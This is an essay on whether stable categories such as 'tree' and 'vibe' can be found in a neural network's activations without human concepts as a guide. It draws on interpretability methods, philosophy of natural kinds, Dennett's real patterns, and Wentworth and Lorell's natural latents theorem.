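# Whether categories such as "tree" and "vibe" can be found inside an AI model without human concepts as a guide

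## What does the question mean?

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a corpus, a very large body of text, most of which people wrote. A trained network sorts its inputs, in that it responds similarly to some and differently to others, and its output depends on the difference. Philosophers call an inventory of what exists an ontology, and a network's way of sorting amounts to a rough one. The question is whether this ontology contains stable categories such as "tree" (in this report, always the plant) or "vibe", and whether a researcher could find them without starting from the human concepts of the same names.

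### From a sentence to activations

Before a language model processes a sentence such as "The tree behind the school lost its leaves," a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". A word as common as "tree" probably stays whole. The model then replaces each token with a starting list of numbers, which is the same every time that token appears.

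After that come the layers, dozens of them in a large model. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the list at every token position and adds to it in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions: at "its" it can bring in material from "tree", so that the list there carries some trace of whose leaves these are. Then a small sub-network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the whole step (minus a rescaling operation) as

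$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the lists after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the lists midway through that layer, after attention and before the MLP. Each layer only adds to the lists, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added.

These lists are the model's activations. The model computes the activation for "tree" in, say, the tenth layer afresh at each occurrence rather than retrieving a stored definition, and the result after "The burning" differs from the result after "The". The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody gives the model a list of categories to use in these computations. *Use and usability*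 (2026), which compares what "representation" means in several sciences, adopts the neutral term "internal state" for such measurements because the state may or may not stand for anything.

### Latent variables, probes and the internal ontology

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that someone assumes in order to explain what they observe. Suppose a passer-by hears rustling behind a school, sees shade on the wall and steps on acorns. A tree behind the school would explain all three observations, and the presence of the tree is the latent variable. A network that has to predict text about schoolyards might do better if its activations encoded a similar variable.

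*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name their hidden factors and then imply that the factors exist in their own right. He treated "verbal ability" as shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. He still thought latent variables like these could help a scientist who had a theory for them to serve. His complaint applies just as well to a pattern of activations that somebody has labelled "tree".

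The usual way to look for such a pattern is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a version for image networks. The researcher runs images with and without the concept through the network and records one layer's activations. A simple statistical model then finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the candidate for "tree", and the researcher can add it to an activation or subtract it to see whether the network's output changes. The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of examples. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction found for "basketball" may stand for orange instead. Similarly, a tree probe may detect greenery rather than trees.

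Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and a network may not use all the information it carries. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must damage or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. The second condition can be hard to meet. Earlier researchers had matched up to 37 units of one image network to "airplane", but Freiesleben reports that in follow-up work, removing units that seemed to represent something reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8 per cent on average (50 per cent in one extreme case).

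Use is also part of the definition of an internal ontology, which is the inventory of things, properties and relations that a model's internal states distinguish and use. Without this requirement, the inventory would be endless. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that any rule dividing the possible activations into two groups formally counts as a distinction. Most such rules are arbitrary and play no part in the computation. An object in a model therefore has to recur across inputs and play a consistent role in the computation. Whatever is active for the tree behind the school should also be active for a willow in a poem, and should affect later predictions there in a similar way.

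One could also infer an ontology from what a model writes. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) does this with ChatGPT's answers, which divide things into living organisms, inanimate objects, abilities and so on. But it also concedes that, strictly speaking, a language model doesn't use an ontology in either of the senses the paper distinguishes. Written answers are at best indirect evidence of a model's internal categories. A model can write "a tree is a living organism" because that sentence is common in its training data, whether or not its activations group trees with other living things.

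### Trees are concrete, "tree" is abstract

"Tree" can refer to four things. The first is the English word, for which the German is "Baum". The second is the concept, which a thinker or system uses to sort things and draw inferences; a forester's is richer than a toddler's. The third is the plants that the concept applies to. The fourth is the category itself, the grouping to which a plant belongs or doesn't, regardless of who is sorting. The word and the concept can occur separately, since "family tree" uses the word for something that isn't a plant, and animals sort things without words.

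Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. In *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) set out the main options: a representation in the mind, an ability (such as telling cats from other things and inferring things about them), or an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word. The working definition above draws on the first two, because a network might meet it without having a mind in any richer sense.

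There are also two ways to define a category. As Freiesleben explains, one can point to everything that falls under it or list conditions, which for a tree might include having a stem, growing roots and consisting of wood. Such a list relies on the concepts "stem", "root" and "wood", so anyone who uses one to describe a model's "tree" object brings in more human concepts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001, with a major revision in 2025) lists trees, rocks and human beings as concrete objects, and sets, properties, concepts and types as standard candidates for abstract ones. Philosophers agree on such cases but not on what distinguishes the two kinds. A common view is that abstract objects cause nothing, so the category "tree" can't fall on a car as an oak can. Nominalists deny that there are any abstract objects. Researchers can search inside a network without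 settling this dispute, because they would find a recurring pattern of numbers that stands for the category, not the category itself. The pattern has effects, and experimenters can alter it.

A vibe is harder to define than a tree. In *A Theory of Vibe* (2017), an essay in the journal Glass Bead, Peli Grietzer, who writes on machine learning and literature, uses an example from the musician Ezra Koenig. Koenig once kept a blog of vibes, and his "rain/grey/British vibe" included a shop that sells wellington boots, a television version of *Brideshead Revisited*, a Scottish electronic duo and New Jersey. These things share no part and no obvious property. An oak is a tree whatever stands next to it, but a vibe belongs to the whole collection. Grietzer calls a vibe "an abstractum that cannot be separated from its concreta". This makes vibes awkward to study with a probe, because someone would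 have to label whole collections. The second way of pinning down a category, by a list of conditions, looks hopeless.

### Three ways to be without a human parallel

"Without a parallel to human concepts" has at least three meanings, which are easily confused. On the **method reading**, the researcher uses no human labels in the search. On the **origin reading**, the object found in the model did not arise from any human concept. On the **content reading**, the object represents something that matches no human concept.

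Probes don't qualify under the method reading, because somebody had to label the examples. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few parts from a large learned dictionary, need no labels, but Pierucci and colleagues observe that researchers commonly judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can name the results. *Asking without Telling* (2020) falls between the two. Its method supplies one coarse yes-or-no distinction and makes a classifier reach the answer through finer subclasses that it forms itself. On two early language models, BERT and ELMo, some subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Another split, between large and small numbers, was missing from the standard labels.

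The origin reading concerns how a model's categories formed, and a language model is a poor place to look for categories that formed without human concepts. Its training data is mostly human writing, and human instructions and preferences then shape it further. Pierucci and colleagues therefore expect a large overlap between its categories and ours, but they also expect some that don't overlap. The content reading applies to these. Researchers might locate an internal pattern, measure it and show what happens when they alter it, without being able to say what it represents. Barez and colleagues' definition of a concept allows for this, because it requires a reusable unit of information but no natural human description.

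How much falls outside human concepts depends on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition the boundary changes over time, since "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. An object that matches no human concept today may match one once someone notices it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, goes further and allows for concepts that people may never acquire because of their intellectual limits. Milder examples are easier to find. An image classifier can recognise sweaters by a texture that people do not rely on, and Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, useful concepts of this sort probably outnumber the ones humans use.

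Suppose a researcher groups a language model's activations by similarity, without labels, and one group turns out to hold mentions of oaks, willows and palms. This group passes on method but almost certainly fails on origin, because the model learned from people who write about trees. Now suppose a network learns from drone footage without captions, and a researcher then finds a direction for trees by training a probe on hand-labelled frames. This direction fails on method because the researcher used human labels to find it, but it passes on origin if we ignore that people chose where to fly the drones.

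Both objects necessarily fail the content reading, because whatever matches "tree" matches a human concept. Only a category close to "tree" could pass, such as a grouping that includes most trees, leaves out some for no reason anyone can state, and adds things nobody would think of putting with them. So when the question is about "tree" itself, only method and origin are open. "Vibe" is less clear-cut. Grietzer thinks that what a person grasps in a vibe is almost impossible to paraphrase, and that people share it by assembling the right set of examples. It is debatable whether that amounts to communicating effectively in Freiesleben's sense.

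### Where a category could come from

If a model does contain an object for "tree", something put it there, and there are three rival explanations.

One possible source of a category is the world itself. Trunks, bark, branches and roots occur together in nature, so any learner with enough exposure might group them together. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for groupings that reflect the structure of the world, regardless of anyone's interests. *Natural Latents* (2025) develops a related idea mathematically, giving conditions under which a latent variable in one agent's ontology is guaranteed to translate into another's.

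A second criterion is usefulness. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which worked for those photographs but would be a poor way to sort dogs anywhere else. A category that lumps trees with pylons is useful for a drone that must avoid collisions, but not for a program that forecasts timber prices.

The third is the corpus. In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. J. R. Firth expressed the idea in a line that Millière and Buckner quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." "Tree" often occurs near "leaves", "branch" and "climb", and a network that predicts words will learn this whether or not trees form a kind. If English speakers had always used one word for trees and pylons, a language model might well have a single object for both. Freiesleben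 leaves open the possibility that human concepts are just social conventions, rather than natural kinds or the product of some task. A language model would learn such conventions from its training text.

All three explanations can apply to the same object. People write about trees partly because trees exist and partly because they want shade and timber. We would therefore expect to find an object for "tree" in a language model under any of the three explanations, and finding one does not by itself show which of them apply.

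## Is "tree" a natural kind?

The world can explain why a model has an object for "tree" only if trees form a grouping in the world, and botanically they form an odd one. Apple trees belong to the same family as strawberries. Oaks are more closely related to strawberries than to maples, and palms are closer to grasses than to any of these. In the Carboniferous period, relatives of today's ankle-high clubmosses grew to thirty metres. Separate lineages have evolved tall trunks many times, and some have later lost them. The smallest branch of the evolutionary tree that includes every tree also includes wheat, dandelions and ferns.

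Someone who knows that a thing is a tree, but not which species, can still predict a good deal about it. It will probably be there next year, it shades whatever grows beneath it, its roots hold soil, it burns, and if it is ten metres tall, it took years to grow.

Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, traces the logical concept of a natural kind to Victorian England. John Stuart Mill thought white things were a poor kind because they share little except whiteness, whereas plants have so much in common that a hundred generations had not discovered it all. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, considers several other criteria that later philosophers proposed, including that kinds support induction, have essences, belong to science or figure in laws. "Tree" fits some of these criteria well and others poorly.

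### Similarity, induction and "grue"

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) begins with two puzzles about induction, which means extending what holds of observed cases to unobserved ones. One comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, ought to count as evidence that all ravens are black. That seems absurd. Quine answered that "raven" and "black" are projectible, meaning that they support induction, but their complements need not be. The things that aren't ravens don't form a kind. Likewise, an oak with roots is some evidence that all trees have roots, but a sock is not, even though it is a non-tree without roots.

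Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is harder. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The same problem arises for trees. Suppose a "treelon" is a tree examined before 2030 or a pylon not examined before then. Every treelon examined so far has had roots, and this supports "all treelons have roots", which implies that pylons first examined after 2030 will have roots.

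Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a person starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue before the date, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green", so the date in "grue" is no reason to reject it. Observations alone therefore can't give a learner a reason to prefer "tree" to "treelon", and the learner has to bring some preference of its own.

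Goodman explained the preference by the history of language. A word is projectible if it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions that held up. On this view, a language model could learn projectible categories from its corpus, because entrenchment depends on how people have used words.

Quine thought that people have an innate sense of similarity. He attributed its success to natural selection, because a sense of similarity that fits nature's regularities leads to better expectations (quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Science then revises this innate sense. Quine notes that a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but is closer to the kangaroo in zoological theory. Trees are a similar case, since an oak looks more like a pine than like a strawberry plant but is more closely related to the strawberry.

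That would make "tree" a category that botany stops needing as it matures. But Quine judges similarity in a mature science by how far things are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine", and this depends on which part of the machine one is studying. In a model of how woodland intercepts rain, a pine can replace an oak far more easily than a strawberry can. Hubálek (2025) quotes a more sceptical note by Quine: "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." On that reading, a pine objectively resembles an oak more than it resembles a moss in certain respects, but people draw the boundary around "tree".

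### Essences: gold, elms and palms

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, and Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) argue that underlying structure, rather than appearance, determines whether something belongs to a kind. According to Kripke and Putnam, when people used the word "gold" long before they knew about atoms, it already referred to whatever their samples were made of. Chemists later discovered that this substance is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. Iron pyrites is yellow and shiny, but it was never gold, even when everyone mistook it for gold.

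Gold is the easy case because many of its properties follow from its atomic number, the number of protons in each atom. This number fixes how many electrons a neutral atom has, and their arrangement explains gold's colour and why it doesn't tarnish. The boundary is also sharp, since no element has 79 and a half protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that atomic number is enough to tell any element from the others. Chemists with different interests would still classify the same things as gold.

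Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts in his community could tell the two apart. Trees as a group have no comparable distinguishing property for experts to find. *Thoughts of Real Kinds* (2014) argues that most of the categories psychologists like to study, such as "bird", "chair", "fruit" and "house", are not natural kinds in the narrow sense that depends on shared properties, including hidden ones. "Tree" seems to be another such category.

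Palms show how "tree" differs from "gold". Some botanists don't call palms trees, because palms have no cambium, the layer of dividing cells that adds a ring of wood to an oak each year. Others do call them trees, though both sides agree about the anatomy. It is hard to see what further discovery could prove either side wrong, whereas we can show that iron pyrites is not gold by counting the protons in its atoms.

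But the lack of a shared essence is only weak evidence that "tree" isn't a natural kind, because tigers might lack one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the long dispute over how to decide which species an organism belongs to, which is hard partly because species evolve and a new one has no sharp beginning. Philosophers of chemistry also dispute whether microstructure sorts molecules as neatly as it sorts elements.

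### Clusters that have a cause

"Tree" has a stronger claim to be a natural kind on Richard Boyd's account. He proposed that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, meaning groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, not by coincidence. No single property is essential, a member can lack a few, and the boundaries may be vague. In *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) argues for treating property-cluster kinds, and even social kinds, on the model of natural kinds if they matter for explanation or induction.

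A plausible mechanism explains why the typical properties of trees occur together. Plants compete for light, and a taller plant shades its neighbours. Height requires a stiff stem that can also carry water a long way up. Building the stem takes years, so the plant has to survive for years and usually reproduces late. Height, stiffness, long life and shade therefore tend to occur together, and this combination has evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages. On Boyd's account, these many separate origins almost count in favour of "tree" being a natural kind, because they suggest that the cluster comes from physics and competition rather than one lineage's history.

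An obvious objection is that different trees hold themselves up by different mechanisms. Oaks and pines thicken their trunks with cambium, palms stiffen theirs with bundles of fibres, and tree ferns rely partly on a mantle of their own roots. A strict reader of Boyd could say that these are several kinds with a family resemblance. I don't think his account forces that conclusion, since the shared pressure to reach light explains why the properties cluster, whichever tissue supports the trunk. But his definition doesn't say how alike the mechanisms must be.

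"Weed" differs from "tree" because it is defined by human interests: a weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it. One gardener may dig up dandelions as weeds while another grows them for salad, and an oak seedling in a flowerbed is a weed even though it can grow into a tree. If all gardeners disappeared, so would the category, but there would still be oaks. "Weed" does support some predictions. Many of the plants that annoy farmers grow fast, produce many seeds and thrive in disturbed soil, because digging and ploughing favour plants with these traits. Human interests therefore also help create the cluster of traits that makes the category predictive.

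### Many real classifications

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993) and earlier papers, John Dupré denies that there has to be one right way to sort living things. His position, which he calls promiscuous realism, is that the world contains many real similarities and differences that cut across one another, and that which ones matter depends on what someone is trying to do. One of his examples is the lily family, which at the time included onions and garlic. Botanists had good reasons for that grouping (they have since moved onions to another family), but cooks had equally good reasons to ignore it.

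Different ways of classifying trees cut across one another. Botanists separate flowering plants from conifers, so they group oaks with daisies rather than with pines. The timber trade divides trees along the same line, so it sells balsa as a hardwood even though balsa is softer than pine. An ecologist studying how much light reaches the ground groups oaks, pines and palms together. On Dupré's view, all of these groupings may be real kinds, and "tree" can be one without matching a single evolutionary lineage.

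One objection to Dupré's view is that it admits too many natural kinds. If every purpose has its own natural kinds, "weed" is as natural as "gold", and the word "natural" no longer distinguishes some categories from others. Dupré can reply that a purpose only selects among similarities that already exist. This reply helps more with "tree" than with "weed", because oaks and pines both intercept light, while the only thing all weeds share is that someone doesn't want them.

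### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test that doesn't mention essences or mechanisms. It starts with six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. It then added different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture, but nobody can tell the noisiest from pure noise.

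One can always send a picture by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). If the picture is fairly clean, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. As the noise grows, the list gets longer, until the rule saves nothing. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss, and those patterns would have been there all along.

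Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, applies the idea to how people come by everyday categories. The shortest possible description of some data is not computable in general, so he uses a practical substitute, total description length:

$$\mathrm{TDL}(M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to state a model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to recover the data given the model. His example is the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12 (he counts one bit per error and ignores the bits needed to say "repeat"). Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying the string out takes 16, so the second rule is the shortest of the three. He leaves out a better rule, which is to repeat "01101110"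 twice. That takes 8 bits and reproduces the string exactly. This rather supports Dennett, since the better pattern was in the data whether or not anyone listed it.

The same calculation works for trees. An imaginary survey records ten yes-or-no facts about each of 100 plants, such as whether it lives past twenty years or shades the ground. Listing every fact takes 1,000 bits. Another way to describe the plants is to mark which are trees (100 bits), give one typical profile for trees and one for everything else (20 bits), and then correct the entries where a plant departs from its profile. If 5 per cent of entries need correcting, locating those 50 exceptions takes about 280 bits, so the whole description takes about 400. The plants could instead be divided by whether their Latin names have an even number of letters. If each fact is true of half the plants in each group, the profiles are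 wrong half the time and the description is longer than the full list.

By this test, "tree" is about as real as an everyday category gets, if actual plants behave roughly like the invented ones. Dennett uses a companion example to show that a precise definition is not enough to make something real. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it has no use, whereas physicists use centres of gravity to represent real forces.

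Dennett's test has two limits. First, *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines his inference from a simple high-level model to a compressed version of the fine-grained data. Second, a pattern is always a pattern in something, which Gładziejewski calls the substrate. He mentions that a large language model is a compressed version of its training corpus. The model's "tree" could therefore be a real pattern in sentences without being one in forests, and passing Dennett's test on text would not show whether the pattern came from trees or from English usage.

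### Does usefulness compete with naturalness?

A category can be useful because it is natural, and this seems true of both "gold" and "tree". "Tree" is useful for predicting shade because height and foliage really do go together. We should expect natural kinds to be useful for something, so the fact that "tree" helps with shade and timber doesn't seem to count against its being natural, though people often treat "useful" and "natural" as alternatives.

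A category can be useful without being natural if it helps with one task and fails at the next, as snow did for telling huskies from wolves. "Tree" helps a builder, a bird-watcher and a firefighter, who have different goals. Networks also learn features that help with more than one task. Freiesleben points out that engineers routinely take a network trained for one task and adapt it to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. Usefulness across many unrelated tasks is evidence that a category is natural, though not proof, because the tasks may all reflect the needs of a single species.

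Colour shows how categories can depend on both the world and people's interests. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on how different languages divide a standard chart of colours. Their theory treats a set of colour words as a trade-off between accuracy and compression, since more words let a speaker be more exact but make the vocabulary more complex. The divisions it predicts closely match the actual ones. Languages differ mainly in how many colour words they have, which the researchers attribute to how much speakers need to communicate about colour. So need sets how fine the divisions are, but where they fall at that level of detail is far from arbitrary.

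Human interests affect the category "tree" most at its outer boundary. *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery* observes that the joints in nature that would separate natural kinds are gaps. There is no gap between trees and shrubs, and hazel can grow as either. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization uses a height of five metres in its definition of forest, which suits forest inventories but doesn't correspond to any break in nature. Languages also differ in where their nearest word for "tree" stops applying. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that many kinds of learner in one environment will converge on about the same high-level categories. It is therefore more plausible for typical trees than for borderline cases.

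### Do people need an innate sense for kinds?

*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, describes natural kinds as one of the problems that AI has to evade instead of solving. Training a network evades it, since an engineer can do so without a theory of kinds. Freiesleben argues that if networks that solve complex prediction tasks develop the same sort of concepts as ours, that would suggest that people also formed their concepts by solving such tasks, and did not need the innate ability to find natural kinds that Quine attributed to them.

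It is unclear whether networks end up with our concepts. A network trained on photographs labelled "tree" did not find that concept on its own. Concepts that nobody labelled are better evidence, and Räz reports that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars apparently developed a detector for airplanes. But he also warns that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" rather than a plane. This is a version of Quine's argument that matching examples never fully determines what a word refers to. Freiesleben adds that noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, so at least some of the features it relies on are not ones we use.

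The step from networks to people also has a gap, because networks start with preferences. In the most common design for images, each unit connects only to neighbouring ones, which builds in an assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Goodman's puzzle implies that every learner needs some such preference, or it would have no reason to prefer "tree" to "treelon". So the argument could show at most that broad preferences are enough and that nobody needs an inborn list of kinds. Quine might have accepted that. He thought natural selection had shaped our sense of similarity because it helped us form successful expectations. If so, prediction shaped that sense on both accounts, and they disagree about how much of the learning took place before birth.

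Freiesleben also doubts that prediction is enough to learn natural kinds. A lender's model may learn that people with more pets are more likely to repay their loans, and buying a bird can then get someone a loan without improving their finances. On Boyd's account, a mechanism must cause a kind's properties to cluster, and training a network only to predict doesn't specifically reward it for distinguishing such a mechanism from a steady coincidence. Freiesleben suggests that learning natural kinds, if there are any, may also require tasks such as generating data or acting in a real environment.

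### Is a vibe a kind of anything?

Koenig's rain/grey/British vibe, which ranged from wellington boots to New Jersey, has no discoverable essence. It fits Quine's immediate sense of similarity better, since people who get the vibe see at once that a new item belongs, but no science has developed to correct their judgments. Dupré could accept the vibe as one more cross-cutting classification, but that would make the worry about "weed" worse.

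Boyd's account gives a mixed answer for vibes, because some have a mechanism that keeps their features together, but that mechanism is social. A café owner who puts in dim lamps and old armchairs also plays jazz because customers expect them together, and the next owner copies the first. Boyd allows for social kinds, so his account covers such a vibe if its cluster of features supports predictions. By Dennett's test, a vibe is real if knowing it lets someone describe a collection more briefly than by listing its contents, for instance by guessing the sixth item from the first five better than chance. Many vibes probably pass, but the data in which they do consist largely of things people made, chose or described. A learner that had seen only uninhabited forests could find the pattern behind "tree" but would have no examples from which to learn the vibe of a café.

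## Can the structure of the world force learners to share objects?

Height, stiffness and long life can occur together in nature without every learner noticing. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that many kinds of learner will converge on the same "natural" abstractions. An abstraction here is a fairly small summary of something complicated that keeps the information needed for prediction. Harwood's essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against roughly this version of the hypothesis.

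The usual argument for the hypothesis is that most details have no effect that anyone could predict from a distance. Wind moves the leaves of an oak all day, so the position of one leaf at noon doesn't help anyone predict what happens on the far side of the field at one o'clock. The oak's height, however, affects where its shadow falls today and next summer. A farmer, a sheep and the program that controls a solar panel have little in common, but all three would do better by tracking the height and can ignore the leaf.

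Wentworth and David Lorell add some evidence from babies in *Natural Latents*. Babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. But babies share a brain design and an evolutionary history with the adults who teach them, which could explain the narrowing just as well. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask what would guarantee a shared category between two agents whose inner workings might be completely different.

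### What Wentworth and Lorell proved

Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, $M^A$ and $M^B$. Both observe at least two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Let these be what a camera records from two patches of one plant, the first low down and the second near the top. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the patches:

$$P[X=x\mid M^A]=P[X=x\mid M^B]\quad\text{for every }x$$

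They may still explain the patches by different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Alice's latent might be whether the plant is a tree, and Bob's might be its species and age. The theorem requires each latent to account for everything that connects the two patches. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda^i,M^i]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda^i,M^i]\;P[X_2\mid\Lambda^i,M^i]\quad\text{for }i=A,B$$

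Bark in the lower patch makes leaves in the upper patch more likely. If Alice already knows that the plant is a tree, and seeing the bark doesn't help her predict the upper patch any better, her latent mediates between the two patches.

The other condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice. She must be able to work out her latent from either patch alone, so there have to be functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

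$$\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice has one, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Someone who knows the value of Bob's latent can therefore work out the value of Alice's, just as someone who knows that a plant is an oak can work out that it is a tree.

The proof is short in the exact case. Once Bob's latent is fixed at some value, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, because both give Alice's latent, and this holds in Bob's model too because he assigns the same probabilities to the patches. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's more intuitive version, whatever the two patches both reveal must have passed through the mediator,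 so the mediator determines it.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob's latent could be a complete copy of the lower patch, $X_1$. This copy mediates between the patches, because once Bob has it, seeing $X_1$ again can't tell him more about the upper patch, $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of this copy, she must be able to recover her latent from the lower patch alone. Bob could equally have copied the upper patch, so she must be able to recover it from that patch too, which is the redundancy condition.

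This makes the conditions necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. Two learners with similar designs could share a category that isn't a natural latent. The guarantee is also one-way. If Bob stores a full copy of the lower patch, his latent contains the information "tree", but he need not have anything we would call an object for trees. The two latents are functions of each other only if Bob's is also natural.

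Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two neighbouring trees tend to have similar heights because they grow in the same soil. Soil quality might explain the whole connection, so it mediates, but one tree's height gives only a rough idea of soil quality, so redundancy fails. If both conditions must hold exactly, a natural latent exists only when each observation alone determines the value of some shared quantity, and the two observations are independent given that value.

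### How much noise can the guarantee survive?

Real patches are noisy, and so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version. They measure failures of redundancy by the entropy $H(\Lambda^A\mid X_j)$, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about Alice's latent after she has seen patch $j$. If this is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ for both patches, and Bob's latent misses perfect mediation by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits, then

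$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Let Alice's latent be one hidden bit, tree or not, with even odds. Each patch reports it wrongly 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Seeing one patch then leaves

$$-0.01\log_2 0.01-0.99\log_2 0.99\approx 0.08\text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, at most 0.16 bits of Alice's can be missing from it, which is about the uncertainty of someone who is 98 per cent sure.

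At an error rate of 20 per cent, a patch leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and the bound comes to 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no question never carries more than one bit of uncertainty, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Leaves and bark can still be decent evidence for a tree, since four reports in five are right.

Pooling observations restores the guarantee. Suppose Alice treats eleven of these poor patches as one observation and another eleven as a second. A majority vote among eleven is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time, which leaves at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this, and their worked example depends on it. In that example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of a thousand. Either batch shows which side the coin favours, unless the coin is nearly fair, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058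 bits.

### "Tree" as the centre of a cluster

In the hidden bit example, Alice already divided plants into trees and others, but the category itself could also be a natural latent. Suppose we plot every plant by its height, stem stiffness and lifespan. If trees form a cluster, a learner can summarise it by its centre and spread, which are the cluster's parameters. Let $X_1$ be ten thousand trees from one continent and $X_2$ ten thousand from another. Both samples give nearly the same estimate of the parameters. If the parameters also account for everything the two samples have in common, they are approximately a natural latent, and "tree" is a property of the cluster rather than a label applied to each plant.

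This difference was central to an exchange in an online discussion of the hypothesis. One participant thought trees were a fairly natural concept because different descriptions, such as "tall green things" and life forms that are more than a tenth cellulose, pick out much the same plants. A defender of the hypothesis answered that the category doesn't depend on where anyone draws its boundary. The defender compared logs, saplings, bushes and petrified trunks, which are all sort-of-trees, to stray points at the edges of a statistical cluster. The cluster's mean and variance can still be exact despite those points.

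The sceptic replied that this works for some shapes of data but not others. If the data come from several overlapping bell curves (Gaussian distributions), one can identify each curve from a large enough sample. If they are spread evenly over an L shape, one can cut the L into two rectangles in two different ways, and no amount of data favours either cut. The sceptic predicted that if two networks had different training data, and preferably different designs, their units for "tree" would often give considerably different scores for how much of a tree a borderline case is.

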